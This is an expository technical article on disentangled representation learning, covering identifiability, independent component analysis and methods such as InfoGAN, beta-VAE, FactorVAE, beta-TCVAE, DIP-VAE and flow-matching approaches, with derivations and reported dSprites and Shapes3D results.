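# Disentangled representation learning and its identifiability impossibility results

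## Factors of variation, latent variable models and identifiability

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to build models that represent each thing that can vary about an input with a separate number. For pictures of a ball on a table, one number would encode the ball's colour, another its size and another its distance from the left edge, so repainting the ball would change only the first number. Researchers call the quantities that vary *factors of variation*. The list of numbers that the model computes is its *code*, and each number in the code is a *latent*. Most of the work attempts this without labels, so the model receives the pictures but no information about which balls are red. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can do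 this for arbitrary data without further assumptions about the model and the data. Much of the later work is a search for sufficient assumptions.

A common first test is dSprites, a set of computer-generated images by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017). Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape. Five factors vary: the shape (square, ellipse or heart), its scale (6 values), its rotation (40 values), and its horizontal and vertical position (32 values each). The set contains every combination exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. The documentation lists colour as a sixth factor, but the colour is always white. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but five numbers are enough to identify it. Moving a heart one step to the right changes many pixels but only one of those numbers.

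Three other datasets recur in the literature. Shapes3D (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*) contains 480,000 rendered scenes of an object in a room. Its factors are floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and viewing angle. Cars3D contains images of car models from different angles. SmallNORB contains photographs of toys, and its factors are the kind of toy, the lighting and the camera's position.

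### Why one latent per factor

Interest in such codes predates deep learning. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, took up the *factorial code*, an idea from Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989). The input can be reconstructed from a factorial code, and the code's elements are statistically independent, so the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code elements. Schmidhuber's example was an eye looking at several objects that move independently. Neighbouring pixels lit by the same object go on and off together, so a factorial code cannot give each pixel its own element, but it can give one to each object's position because the positions vary independently.

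Schmidhuber expected the code to have several benefits. It would split a scene into things that belong together. A network trained on top of it would learn faster because its inputs would no longer carry overlapping information. Spare elements would settle on a constant value, so the code would be no longer than necessary. And if two previously independent elements began to vary together, that would indicate something new in the environment. His method gave each code element a small network that predicted the element's value from all the others. He trained the predictors to reduce their error and the code elements to increase it, until no element helped predict another. He acknowledged that the experiments were toy problems and thought it quite possible that the general problem was computationally intractable. When a run went badly, he started again from new initial weights until he found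 a nearly factorial code.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent's 2013 review of representation learning gave later work on disentanglement its vocabulary. It describes a good representation as one that makes classifiers and other predictors easier to build, and a disentangled representation as one that separates the distinct, informative factors in the data. Locatello and colleagues list the benefits that researchers have since hoped for from disentangled representations: easier learning from few labels, transfer to new tasks, a way to discard irrelevant factors, and answers to questions about how an image would have looked if one thing had been different. Experiments are needed to establish whether disentangled representations provide any of these benefits.

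The goal changed between 1992 and 2013. Schmidhuber asked for latents that are independent of each other, while the later goal is latents that match the factors. If the factors are independent, latents that match them are independent too. The converse, that independent latents match the factors, needs an argument, and it is false in the simplest case.

### The generative model

Work on disentanglement nearly always starts by assuming that data are generated in two steps. First, a process draws a vector of factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) from a distribution p(z). Then it draws the observation x, such as an image, from a distribution p(x|z). The factors are usually assumed to be independent, so that p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d). The goal is to learn a function r(x) that maps an observation to a code. Informally, r is usually called disentangled if changing one factor changes a single coordinate of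 the code, but the formal definitions do not all agree with this or with each other.

In dSprites the assumptions hold by construction. Every combination of factor values appears once, so knowing the shape doesn't help predict the position, and each combination has exactly one image. Locatello and colleagues also made three variants in which the second step is random, using random colours for the shapes, a noisy background, or a background of patches from Munch's *The Scream*. Ordinary photographs fit the assumptions less well. Cars are mostly on roads, so object and background are not independent, and nobody has a list of the true factors of a street scene. Even when the factors are known, unsupervised training uses only the images, and researchers use the factors afterwards to score the code.

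### The variational autoencoder

Most of this work trains variational autoencoders (VAEs), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A VAE follows the two-step account, with latents drawn from a distribution p(z) that the designer chooses in advance, called the prior, and a neural network, called the decoder, that turns latents into a distribution over images, p(x|z). Unfortunately, papers use z for both the true factors and the model's latents, even though whether the two coincide is in dispute.

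The goal is to adjust the decoder so that the training images are as probable as possible under the model. The probability of an image x is p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, an integral over every possible code z. Because a neural network defines p(x|z), there is no practical way to compute this integral exactly. For the same reason, there is no practical way to compute p(z|x), the distribution of codes that could have produced a given image. Kingma and Welling added a second network, the encoder, whose output q(z|x) approximates p(z|x).

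1. The encoder takes the image and outputs two numbers for each latent, a mean μ and a variance σ² (in practice its logarithm). Together they describe a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix: given the image, the uncertainty about one latent has nothing to do with the uncertainty about another.
2. The program draws a sample from this Gaussian. It takes a random number ε from a standard normal distribution for each latent and sets z = μ + σε. Written this way, the randomness sits outside the network, and gradients can pass through μ and σ to the encoder's weights.
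3. The decoder takes the sample and outputs, for each pixel, the probability that it is white.
4. The program computes the objective and adjusts both networks by gradient ascent.

The objective is a quantity that can never exceed the log probability of the image, the *evidence lower bound*:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation, taken over samples from the encoder, is the reconstruction term. It is high when the decoder assigns a high probability to the input image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The KL term keeps the encoder's output close to the prior. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), so the bound is exact when the encoder's distribution q(z|x) equals the true posterior p(z|x).

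The standard prior is a set of independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the KL term a sum over latents of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to this sum and carries no information about the image. A latent with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 for an image adds about 2.3 nats. Using a latent therefore lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the KL term. Locatello and colleagues gave their VAEs ten latents, while dSprites has five varying factors. The surplus latents can match the prior without adding to the KL term, much like Schmidhuber's constant code elements.

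After training, researchers usually take the vector of means μ as the code r(x). The density of the standard normal prior depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the latent space leaves the prior unchanged. The encoder's diagonal covariance, however, is tied to the coordinate axes, and later work found that this choice matters a good deal for disentanglement.

### Identifiability

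Even if a model had unlimited training data and its distribution of generated images matched the real one exactly, we still couldn't tell whether its latents were the factors of variation, because a different set of latents might match the data just as well. The property needed to rule this out is *identifiability*. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model with parameters θ as identifiable if any two parameter settings that produce the same distribution of observations are the same setting.

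Coin flips illustrate identifiability. If a real coin has an unknown probability of heads, enough flips determine that probability, so the model is identifiable. The model is not identifiable if the "coin" is a program that draws a number from a Gaussian with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ and prints heads if the number is positive, because the probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A program with μ = 1 and σ = 1 prints heads 84 per cent of the time, and so does one with μ = 2 and σ = 2. More flips cannot distinguish them, and neither can a better algorithm, because identifiability is a property of the model and does not depend on how it is fitted.

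Taken literally, the definition is too strict for latent variables, because the data cannot determine the order of the factors or whether to measure position in pixels or centimetres. Researchers therefore usually require identifiability only up to harmless changes, namely reordering the latents, rescaling them and flipping their signs. Nonlinear models require allowing more changes, because the decoder can undo any increasing function applied to an individual latent.

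Whether an indeterminacy is harmless depends on how the latents are used. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, make this precise by asking whether a task gives the same result under every version of the latents that the data allow. Suppose the data determine the code only up to a rotation. A search for similar images by distance between codes is unaffected, since rotation preserves distances. But a user who wants to change only an object's size by adjusting the third latent may fail, because the rotation can mix size with other factors. Xi and Bloem-Reddy also note that recovering the "true" factors presupposes that such factors exist and that the model can describe the real process. Both assumptions are plausible for dSprites, whose images were generated by a program, but uncertain for photographs.

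### Linear independent component analysis

The simplest case is linear. In independent component analysis (ICA), an unknown invertible matrix A mixes n independent sources s, and we observe only the mixtures x = As. A typical use is to recover four signals from four recordings, each a different mixture of those signals.

Start with two sources, both standard Gaussians. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

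which depends on the sources only through their distance from the origin. Turn the axes by 45 degrees and define t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. So t₁ and t₂ are again two independent standard Gaussians, and the same holds for every other angle. If U is the rotation, the observations fit x = As and x = (AUᵀ)(Us) equally well. Counting gives the same answer. A Gaussian with mean zero is fully described by its covariances, of which two signals have three (two variances and one covariance), while A has four unknown entries. The one that is missing is the angle.

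If a sprite's positions across a set of images followed a round Gaussian distribution, a code could use one latent for horizontal position and one for vertical position, or one latent for each diagonal. The latents would be independent in both cases, so a method based only on independence, such as Schmidhuber's, would not favor either code.

The positions in dSprites, however, fill a square. Let s₁ and s₂ each be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The diagonal coordinate t₁ reaches its largest value only at the top right corner, where t₂ must be zero. The two diagonal coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, so the rotation can be detected.

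*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) built a general method on this. It presented ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, the standard technique for finding uncorrelated directions in data. Principal component analysis uses only correlations, so it cannot distinguish the square from its rotated copy. Comon proved that if at most one of the sources is Gaussian, any linear unmixing that makes the outputs independent recovers the sources, up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s and give a short proof for smooth densities, which reduces to one line when there are two sources.

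Decorrelating and rescaling the observations leaves only a rotation by some angle θ to find (a reflection merely flips a sign). Suppose that the outputs y₁ = s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ and y₂ = s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ are independent. Then the log density of the pair is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, and its mixed second derivative must be zero. With g₁ and g₂ for the log densities of the two sources, that derivative works out as

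sin θ cos θ · [g₁″(s₁) − g₂″(s₂)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂

Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees and the outputs are the sources, perhaps swapped or with a sign flipped, or the bracket is zero everywhere. Since s₁ and s₂ vary separately, the bracket can be zero everywhere only if both second derivatives equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, which makes the density Gaussian. A rotation by any other angle is therefore undetectable only if both sources are Gaussian. If just one is Gaussian, the rotation can still be detected because the other source's second derivative varies.

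The theorem also suggests how to find the sources. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian than its parts, so one can look for combinations of the observed signals that are least Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that linear unmixing of time series can also work without relying on non-Gaussianity, if the sources have different correlations over time or if their variances change.

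*Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) replaces independence with a weaker condition, pairwise mean independence, under which the value of one source does not shift the average of another. Non-Gaussianity is then no longer sufficient for identifiability, and the sources have to satisfy further conditions. The difference between mean independence and full independence has some bearing on Schmidhuber's scheme, whose predictors estimate averages. He noted that, for codes with real-valued elements, unpredictability in that sense does not guarantee independence.

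A VAE with a standard normal prior violates Comon's condition because all of its latents are Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues call it curious that so many deep generative models reintroduce the old rotation problem in this way. If the latents are rotated, the decoder can undo the rotation before generating the image, so the rotated model produces exactly the same images with the same probabilities. A non-Gaussian prior would not be enough to fix this, because Comon's theorem assumes that the mixing is linear. When the decoder can be nonlinear, independence no longer determines the sources, whatever their distributions.

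## 2016–2018: generative models trained to separate factors

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers published half a dozen methods for separating the factors of variation in images without labels, none of which removes the indeterminacy of nonlinear models. Each method adds a term to a generative model's training objective, or changes the weight of an existing term, in the hope that the trained model will use one latent per factor. InfoGAN adds a reward for latents whose values can be inferred from the generated image. The methods based on VAEs more strongly penalize latents that deviate from an independent prior or depend on each other.

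### InfoGAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a real or generated image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training makes the discriminator better at telling real images from generated ones, and the generator better at producing images that the discriminator can't tell from real ones. This objective doesn't constrain how the generator uses its random numbers, so a single number may affect many features of the image. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) notes that it is easy to construct a perfect generative model with an arbitrarily bad representation.

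InfoGAN splits the random input into noise z and a few latents c, and adds a reward for high mutual information between c and the generated image x. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the latents:

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c|x)

Here H(c) is the entropy of the latents, which measures the uncertainty about their values before seeing the image, and H(c|x) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Without the reward, the generator could produce perfect images without using c.

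Computing H(c|x) requires the distribution of latents that could have produced a given image, which is not available. InfoGAN therefore adds a third network whose output Q(c|x) approximates this distribution, and maximises a lower bound:

I(c; x) ≥ H(c) + E[log Q(c|x)]

To estimate the expectation, the program draws values for c, generates an image from them, and checks how much probability Q assigns to the values it drew. Those values serve as labels, so training Q is ordinary supervised learning. The gap in the inequality is the average KL divergence between the true distribution of c given x and Q's estimate of it, so the bound is exact when the two match. Q shares most of its layers with the discriminator, so it adds very little computation. A weight λ sets the size of the reward relative to the GAN's own objective.

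The first experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and a single latent with ten equally likely values. The bound quickly reached its maximum, which is the latent's entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. In an ordinary GAN with Q attached but no reward, the images contained little information about the latent.

Chen, Duan and colleagues then added two continuous latents, each uniform between −1 and 1. The ten-valued latent came to select the digit. When they matched each of its values to a digit, it classified MNIST with a 5 per cent error rate. One continuous latent controlled the digit's slant and the other its width, and both still produced plausible digits when varied from −2 to 2, beyond the training range. No image had a label, but choosing a ten-valued latent for a data set with ten digits put some knowledge about the factors into the model.

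The other results are harder to interpret. On rendered faces, InfoGAN found latents for head direction and elevation, lighting and face width, and on rendered chairs it found latents for rotation and width. For each factor, the published figure shows whichever of five runs most resembled earlier supervised results. The settings also differed by factor. For the chairs, the weight on the continuous latents was 10 for rotation and 0.05 for width. The figures therefore show that the method can find each of these factors, but not that one model finds all of them or that a typical run finds any. On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, some of the ten latents tracked head direction, glasses, hairstyle and emotion.

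InfoGAN's mutual information term cannot explain the separation of slant from width. Suppose the generator first applied an invertible map that mixed its two continuous latents but kept their joint distribution uniform. The distribution of images would not change, and Q could learn to invert the map, so the objective would have the same value even though each latent now affected both slant and width. If InfoGAN still separates the two factors, the cause must be the networks or their training.

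### β-VAE and latent traversals

In 2017, Higgins and colleagues at DeepMind introduced β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term of the VAE objective by a constant β:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

This is the ordinary VAE when β = 1. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) reports that Higgins and colleagues used values between 4 and 250, depending on the data set. The argument for a large β was that pulling the code more strongly towards the prior, whose latents are independent, should make the code more independent and leave room for only the most useful information.

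In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) tried to explain why this works. They describe each latent as a noisy channel. The encoder sends a mean μ blurred by noise σ, so the decoder may confuse the codes of images with similar means. A large β forces the codes of different images to overlap. This adds the least reconstruction error when the overlapping codes belong to similar images, so the model tends to give similar images nearby codes.

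They illustrated this with images of a single blurry dot, whose only factors are its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four latents, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. The evidence came from *latent traversals*, which became the standard way to inspect these models. To make one, a researcher encodes an image, changes one latent in steps from −3 to 3 with the others fixed, and decodes at each step. In the β-VAE's traversals, the dot slid smoothly in one direction. In the ordinary VAE's traversals, the dot also moved smoothly for the most part, but it jumped at some points, and near those points the decoder sometimes drew two dots.

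Traversals are useful for exposing failures, but Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, argue that they are a poor basis for comparing methods. A fair comparison would need traversals from many starting images, many random seeds and several points in training, and a person would have to judge them all. At the time, there was no other way to evaluate methods on data without known factors, so much of the evidence on photographs of faces consists of selected traversals.

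Burgess and colleagues also proposed a change to the training objective. They reasoned that a model with very little capacity will encode whatever improves the reconstruction most. For dSprites this is position, because drawing a shape a few pixels off makes nearly every edge pixel wrong. As capacity grows, encoding position more precisely improves the reconstruction less and less, until encoding scale as well improves it more. They tested this with a simplified model that received the true factors as input and learned only how much noise to add to each. Training held the total KL near a target C, which rose from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats the model transmitted only the two position factors. It began to transmit scale at about 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the right shape by about 15 nats and the right rotation by about 24.

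This model had the factors separated for it in advance, so the experiment supports the claim about order and says nothing about whether an ordinary encoder would separate them. For that, Burgess and colleagues suggested that the encoder's diagonal covariance pushes each new factor into a latent of its own, a suggestion that later work examined in detail. They then applied the rising target to a real VAE, with the objective

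E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

Later papers call this method AnnealedVAE. Burgess and colleagues set γ to 1,000, large enough to keep the KL close to its target. On dSprites, they raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. On a coloured version of dSprites, the traversals showed separate latents for vertical position, horizontal position, scale, shape and rotation, three more for colour, and two that did nothing. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye, unlike those of β-VAE. The paper gives no disentanglement scores for this model, so its evidence of disentanglement comes from the traversals.

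### What the KL term contains

Averaged over the data set, the KL term is a sum of three quantities, and β-VAE penalises all of them. Let q(z) be the aggregated posterior, which is the distribution of codes obtained by picking an image at random and sampling from the encoder's output for it. Let q(z_j) be the corresponding distribution of latent j alone. Since the prior is a product, p(z) = ∏ p(z_j), one can write

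log [q(z|x) / p(z)] = log [q(z|x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / ∏ q(z_j)] + Σ log [q(z_j) / p(z_j)]

because the added terms cancel. Averaging both sides over the images and their sampled codes gives

E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(z_j)) + Σ KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

Chen, Li and colleagues published this split in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018), and Kim and Mnih used a version that keeps the last two terms as one. The first term, I(x; z), is the mutual information between image and code. The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the latents are independent of each other over the data set. The last term is a sum that measures how far each latent's own distribution is from the prior.

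Take two latents that have, over the whole data set, a joint Gaussian distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Their total correlation is

−½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = −½ ln 0.36 = 0.51 nats

Each latent taken alone has exactly the prior's distribution, so the per-latent KL is zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives independent latents with variances 1.8 and 0.2, so the total correlation becomes zero. The per-latent KL rises to ½(1.8 − 1 − ln 1.8) + ½(0.2 − 1 − ln 0.2) = 0.11 + 0.40 = 0.51 nats. The rotation has moved all 0.51 nats from the total correlation to the per-latent KL. Since β-VAE weights the two terms equally, this part of its objective has the same value at either angle. A heavier weight on total correlation alone would give the rotated latents a lower penalty.

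The split also explains why β-VAE's reconstructions are blurred. In an ordinary VAE, storing one more nat of information about the image adds one nat to the mutual information penalty, so the objective improves only if the log probability of the reconstruction rises by more than one nat. With β = 4, it has to rise by more than four. The code leaves out details that raise it by less, so images that differ only in those details get nearly the same code. The decoder outputs one probability per pixel, so its best output for an ambiguous code is the average of the images that might have produced it, and averaging many slightly different outlines blurs them. If β is higher still, the code also loses whole factors, such as a heart's rotation, so no latent can represent them. Kim and Mnih conclude that the most disentangled β-VAE has a β somewhat above 1 and reconstructs worse than an ordinary VAE.

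The total KL can be much larger than the mutual information between image and code. Identifying one of the 737,280 images in dSprites takes ln 737,280, or about 13.5 nats, so the mutual information cannot exceed that. When Burgess and colleagues raised the KL to 25 nats on this data set, at least 11.5 nats of it must have been total correlation and per-latent KL.

The methods that followed β-VAE leave the weight on mutual information at 1 and raise the weight on one or both of the other terms:

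| Method | Mutual information | Total correlation | Per-latent KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |
| DIP-VAE, before approximation | 1 | 1 + λ | 1 + λ |

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE therefore have the same objective, with β = 1 + γ. They differ in how they estimate the total correlation.

### FactorVAE

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE adds a penalty of γ times the total correlation to the ordinary VAE objective. Computing the total correlation directly is slow because the aggregated posterior is a mixture with one Gaussian for every training image. On dSprites, its density at a single code is a sum of 737,280 terms. However, the aggregated posterior is easy to sample from, and a classifier can use the samples to estimate the total correlation.

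1. The encoder processes a batch of 64 images, and the program samples one code for each. These are samples from q(z).
2. The program samples codes for a second batch and shuffles each latent separately among them. A shuffled code may combine the first latent of one image with the second latent of another. Each latent keeps its own distribution but no longer depends on the others, so these codes are approximately samples from ∏ q(z_j).
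3. A discriminator network receives a code and outputs D(z), its estimate of the probability that the code is an unshuffled one. For an ideal discriminator, D/(1 − D) equals q(z)/∏ q(z_j).
4. The average of log [D/(1 − D)] over the unshuffled codes is then an estimate of the total correlation. The program puts it into the objective and updates the VAE.
5. The program updates the discriminator so that it distinguishes shuffled from unshuffled codes better.

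If the latents are independent, shuffling makes no difference. The best discriminator outputs ½ for every code, and the penalty is zero.

FactorVAE's discriminator compares codes with about ten numbers, whereas a GAN's compares images with thousands of pixels. GAN training is often unstable because real and generated images hardly overlap, but Kim and Mnih found FactorVAE's training stable with batches of 64. The discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training, and it fell further when γ was larger.

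On dSprites, averaged over ten random seeds, the best setting of FactorVAE (γ = 40) scored about 0.82 on a disentanglement score that Kim and Mnih introduced in the same paper. The best setting of β-VAE (β = 4) scored about 0.73 with similar reconstruction error. In the traversals, the best models of both kinds had latents for horizontal position, vertical position and scale, but they had trouble with rotation and did not capture shape reliably. Kim and Mnih attributed the problem with shape partly to the use of continuous Gaussian latents for a factor that takes only three values.

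On Shapes3D, the best run of each method reached a perfect score of 1.00. The methods' average scores were similar, and FactorVAE reconstructed slightly better. Across many random seeds, however, both had difficulty separating shape from scale, so a good result depended partly on the seed even though the data were synthetic and the factors independent.

Kim and Mnih also trained a more stable version of InfoGAN on dSprites, with four continuous latents and one three-valued latent to match the dataset's factors. They tried many settings, and all scored low. In the best run, the model learned a separate latent only for scale, and the three-valued latent, intended for shape, carried information about position. They had reproduced the original MNIST results with the same method, and suspected that InfoGAN depends heavily on its network design, which they had not tuned much.

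Kim and Mnih warn that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentangling independent factors. If the encoder outputs the prior for every image, the total correlation is zero and the code contains no information. The total correlation is also zero if every latent but one has collapsed to the prior, no matter how many factors the remaining latent mixes. They conclude that one must also check the reconstruction error.

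The rotation problem of Gaussian latents remains even if the model reconstructs the data well and its aggregated posterior matches the prior exactly, which makes the total correlation and the per-latent KL both zero.

### β-TCVAE

The method of Chen, Li and colleagues, β-TCVAE, needs no second network. To estimate log q(z) for a code z sampled from image i, it uses the other images in the same batch. With N images in the data set and M in the batch, the estimate is

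log q(z) ≈ log [ (1/NM) Σ_j q(z|x_j) ]

where the sum runs over the batch, including image i itself. A sum over a random batch that left out image i would usually be far too small. Of the hundreds of thousands of Gaussians in the mixture, the one that z came from gives it by far the highest density, and a random batch would probably miss it. The same formula applied to one latent at a time gives log q(z_j).

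The estimate is biased downwards. For example, if no two images' codes overlap, the true density is q(z|x_i)/N and the estimate is M times smaller. The error can affect the gradients because its size generally depends on how much the codes overlap, whereas a constant factor would only shift the logarithm by a constant. An appendix to the paper gives an unbiased estimator of q(z).

The main experiments used dSprites, a set of rendered faces and a new score, the mutual information gap, which runs from 0 to 1. Shape in dSprites and identity in the faces were treated as noise, leaving only ordered factors such as position, rotation and lighting. β-TCVAE had the highest median score of the methods compared, but Chen, Li and colleagues report that while the better half of its runs scored relatively high, runs in the other half could still do poorly. FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE on dSprites, reversing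 the ranking in Kim and Mnih's paper, published the same year. This comparison used fully connected networks, whereas Kim and Mnih had used convolutional ones.

Chen, Li and colleagues present their results as evidence that total correlation is what matters for disentanglement. Lower total correlation went with higher scores for β-TCVAE models, and the relation was weaker for β-VAE. Each point in that analysis is an average over 40 random initialisations at one value of β. The result therefore supports raising β, but it does not show that, among runs with the same β, the one with the lowest total correlation is the most disentangled. They also found no significant difference in performance when they removed the penalty on mutual information, which fits their claim that the weight on total correlation is the one worth tuning.

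"Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders" also tested β-TCVAE on factors that were not independent, by sampling some combinations of the faces' horizontal and vertical angles up to four times as often as others. The model could still separate the two angles, but it did so in a smaller share of runs.

The traversals cover richer data. On chairs, β-TCVAE found the four properties that β-VAE had found (rotation, size, leg style and backrest), as well as the chair's material and the rotation of a swivel chair's legs. A smaller penalty on mutual information would make it easier for the code to hold subtle features like these last two. On CelebA, Chen, Li and colleagues count 15 attributes, among them baldness, skin colour, smile and width of face. To show them, they moved some latents up to six standard deviations from the mean, far outside the range of ordinary photographs.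 Some of the attributes share a latent, which is a failure if the goal is one latent per factor, although the traversals look convincing. One latent adds a moustache in one direction and glasses in the other, and another does the same with a smile and a shadow.

### DIP-VAE

Kumar and colleagues observe that a code with independent latents needs an aggregated posterior q(z) that factorises. An ordinary VAE would achieve this if training succeeded perfectly, because q(z) would then equal the prior p(z). In practice it falls short, so their model, DIP-VAE (*disentangled inferred prior*), adds a penalty on the distance between q(z) and p(z). This penalty applies only to the average over all images, so individual codes can stay far apart. β-VAE instead pulls the encoder's output for every image towards the prior, which removes information about the image.

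The distance itself is as hard to compute as the total correlation, so Kumar and colleagues match covariances instead. The prior's covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a Gaussian encoder, the covariance of the sampled codes is the sum of two parts:

Cov[z] = E[Σ(x)] + Cov[μ(x)]

Σ(x) is the diagonal matrix of variances that the encoder outputs for image x, and μ(x) is the vector of means. DIP-VAE-I penalises Cov[μ(x)], and DIP-VAE-II penalises the full Cov[z]. In both cases, with C for the matrix in question, the penalty is

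λ_od Σ_{i≠j} C_ij² + λ_d Σ_i (C_ii − 1)²

and the program estimates C from the current batch. Two latents with unit variance and a correlation of 0.8 add 2 × 0.64 × λ_od, or 1.28 λ_od.

DIP-VAE-II does not penalise a surplus latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, because its total variance is 1, but DIP-VAE-I adds a penalty of λ_d because the latent's mean never varies. The easiest way for the model to reduce this penalty may be to split an already encoded factor across two latents. DIP-VAE-I therefore works best when the number of latents is close to the number of factors, and *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) left it out of a comparison because it implicitly assumes that the number of factors is known.

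Zero covariance is a weaker criterion than independence. The positions in dSprites form a square, and a covariance penalty, like principal component analysis, cannot distinguish axes along its sides from axes along its diagonals, whereas total correlation can. On dSprites, Kumar and colleagues also penalised the third moments of the codes in DIP-VAE-II, but by symmetry these are zero for both pairs of axes.

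Their results on dSprites include a new score, SAP, which is high when one latent predicts a factor much better than any other latent does:

| Method | SAP score | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.042 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 0.081 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 0.550 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I, λ_od = 10 | 0.189 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ_od = 5 | 0.219 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ_od = 500 | 0.525 | 0.0079 |

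Kumar and colleagues write that their objective creates no conflict between disentanglement and reconstruction. The table supports this for small penalties, since DIP-VAE-I more than quadruples the VAE's score with almost no increase in error. But DIP-VAE-II reaches a high score of 0.525 only with more than four times the VAE's error, a substantial loss, though still better than β-VAE at β = 60. Kumar and colleagues note that every shape in that β-VAE's traversals looks like a "hazy blob". On CelebA, which has many more factors, DIP-VAE-I came close to the highest score with almost no loss of quality.

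The penalty weights have to suit the data. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) still uses DIP-VAE-II as a benchmark, with λ_od values from 0.01 to 5 across data that include faces, gene expression and football statistics. A researcher who knows the factors can choose the weight that gives the best score, but it is not obvious how to choose when the factors are unknown.

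Kim and Mnih; Chen, Li and colleagues; and Kumar and colleagues each introduced a new disentanglement score along with a new method, and the scores do not always agree. The methods were not compared under equal conditions until a later study by Locatello and colleagues.

### Diffusion and flow-matching models

Diffusion models have since replaced VAEs and GANs as the usual way to generate images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. It has no compact latent code, so researchers who want disentangled latents have to add one. They commonly train an encoder that outputs a few vectors, often called tokens, and supply these to the network that removes the noise.

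*Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) criticizes AnnealedVAE's capacity schedule as set by hand and hard to control on new data. It replaces the schedule with a diffusion model, in which the amount of information already increases over the denoising steps. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several other designs. DisDiff separates factors across the denoising steps, FDAE splits an image into pairs of content and mask, and EncDiff uses an attention mechanism to let each token affect the image separately.

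Chi and colleagues' method uses flow matching, which replaces the many small denoising steps with a smooth path. A pretrained network first compresses the image to a smaller array y₁. During training, the program draws an array of Gaussian noise y₀, picks a random point on the straight line from y₀ to y₁, and trains a network to predict the direction y₁ − y₀ given that point. To generate an image, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted directions. The network also receives 20 tokens that an encoder extracts from the image. At every location in the array, an attention mechanism divides the predicted movement among the tokens, and a penalty discourages the tokens from having similar shares.

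Total correlation does not appear in this objective. Each token's share is the same movement multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, so two shares overlap unless the tokens act on different parts of the array. Acting on different parts makes sense for the colour of a wall and the colour of the floor, but less sense for the colour and shape of one object, which occupy the same place.

On MPI3D-toy, a set of rendered images with seven factors, the method scored 0.931 on Kim and Mnih's metric, against 0.152 for FactorVAE and 0.930 for DyGA, the strongest earlier diffusion method. On Shapes3D it tied with DyGA at 1.000. These are Chi and colleagues' own comparisons, and the gap to FactorVAE reflects nearly a decade of progress in generative models as well as the use of a pretrained encoder. Image quality on CelebA improved greatly over the same period, so the blurred reconstructions of 2017 are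 no longer the main obstacle.

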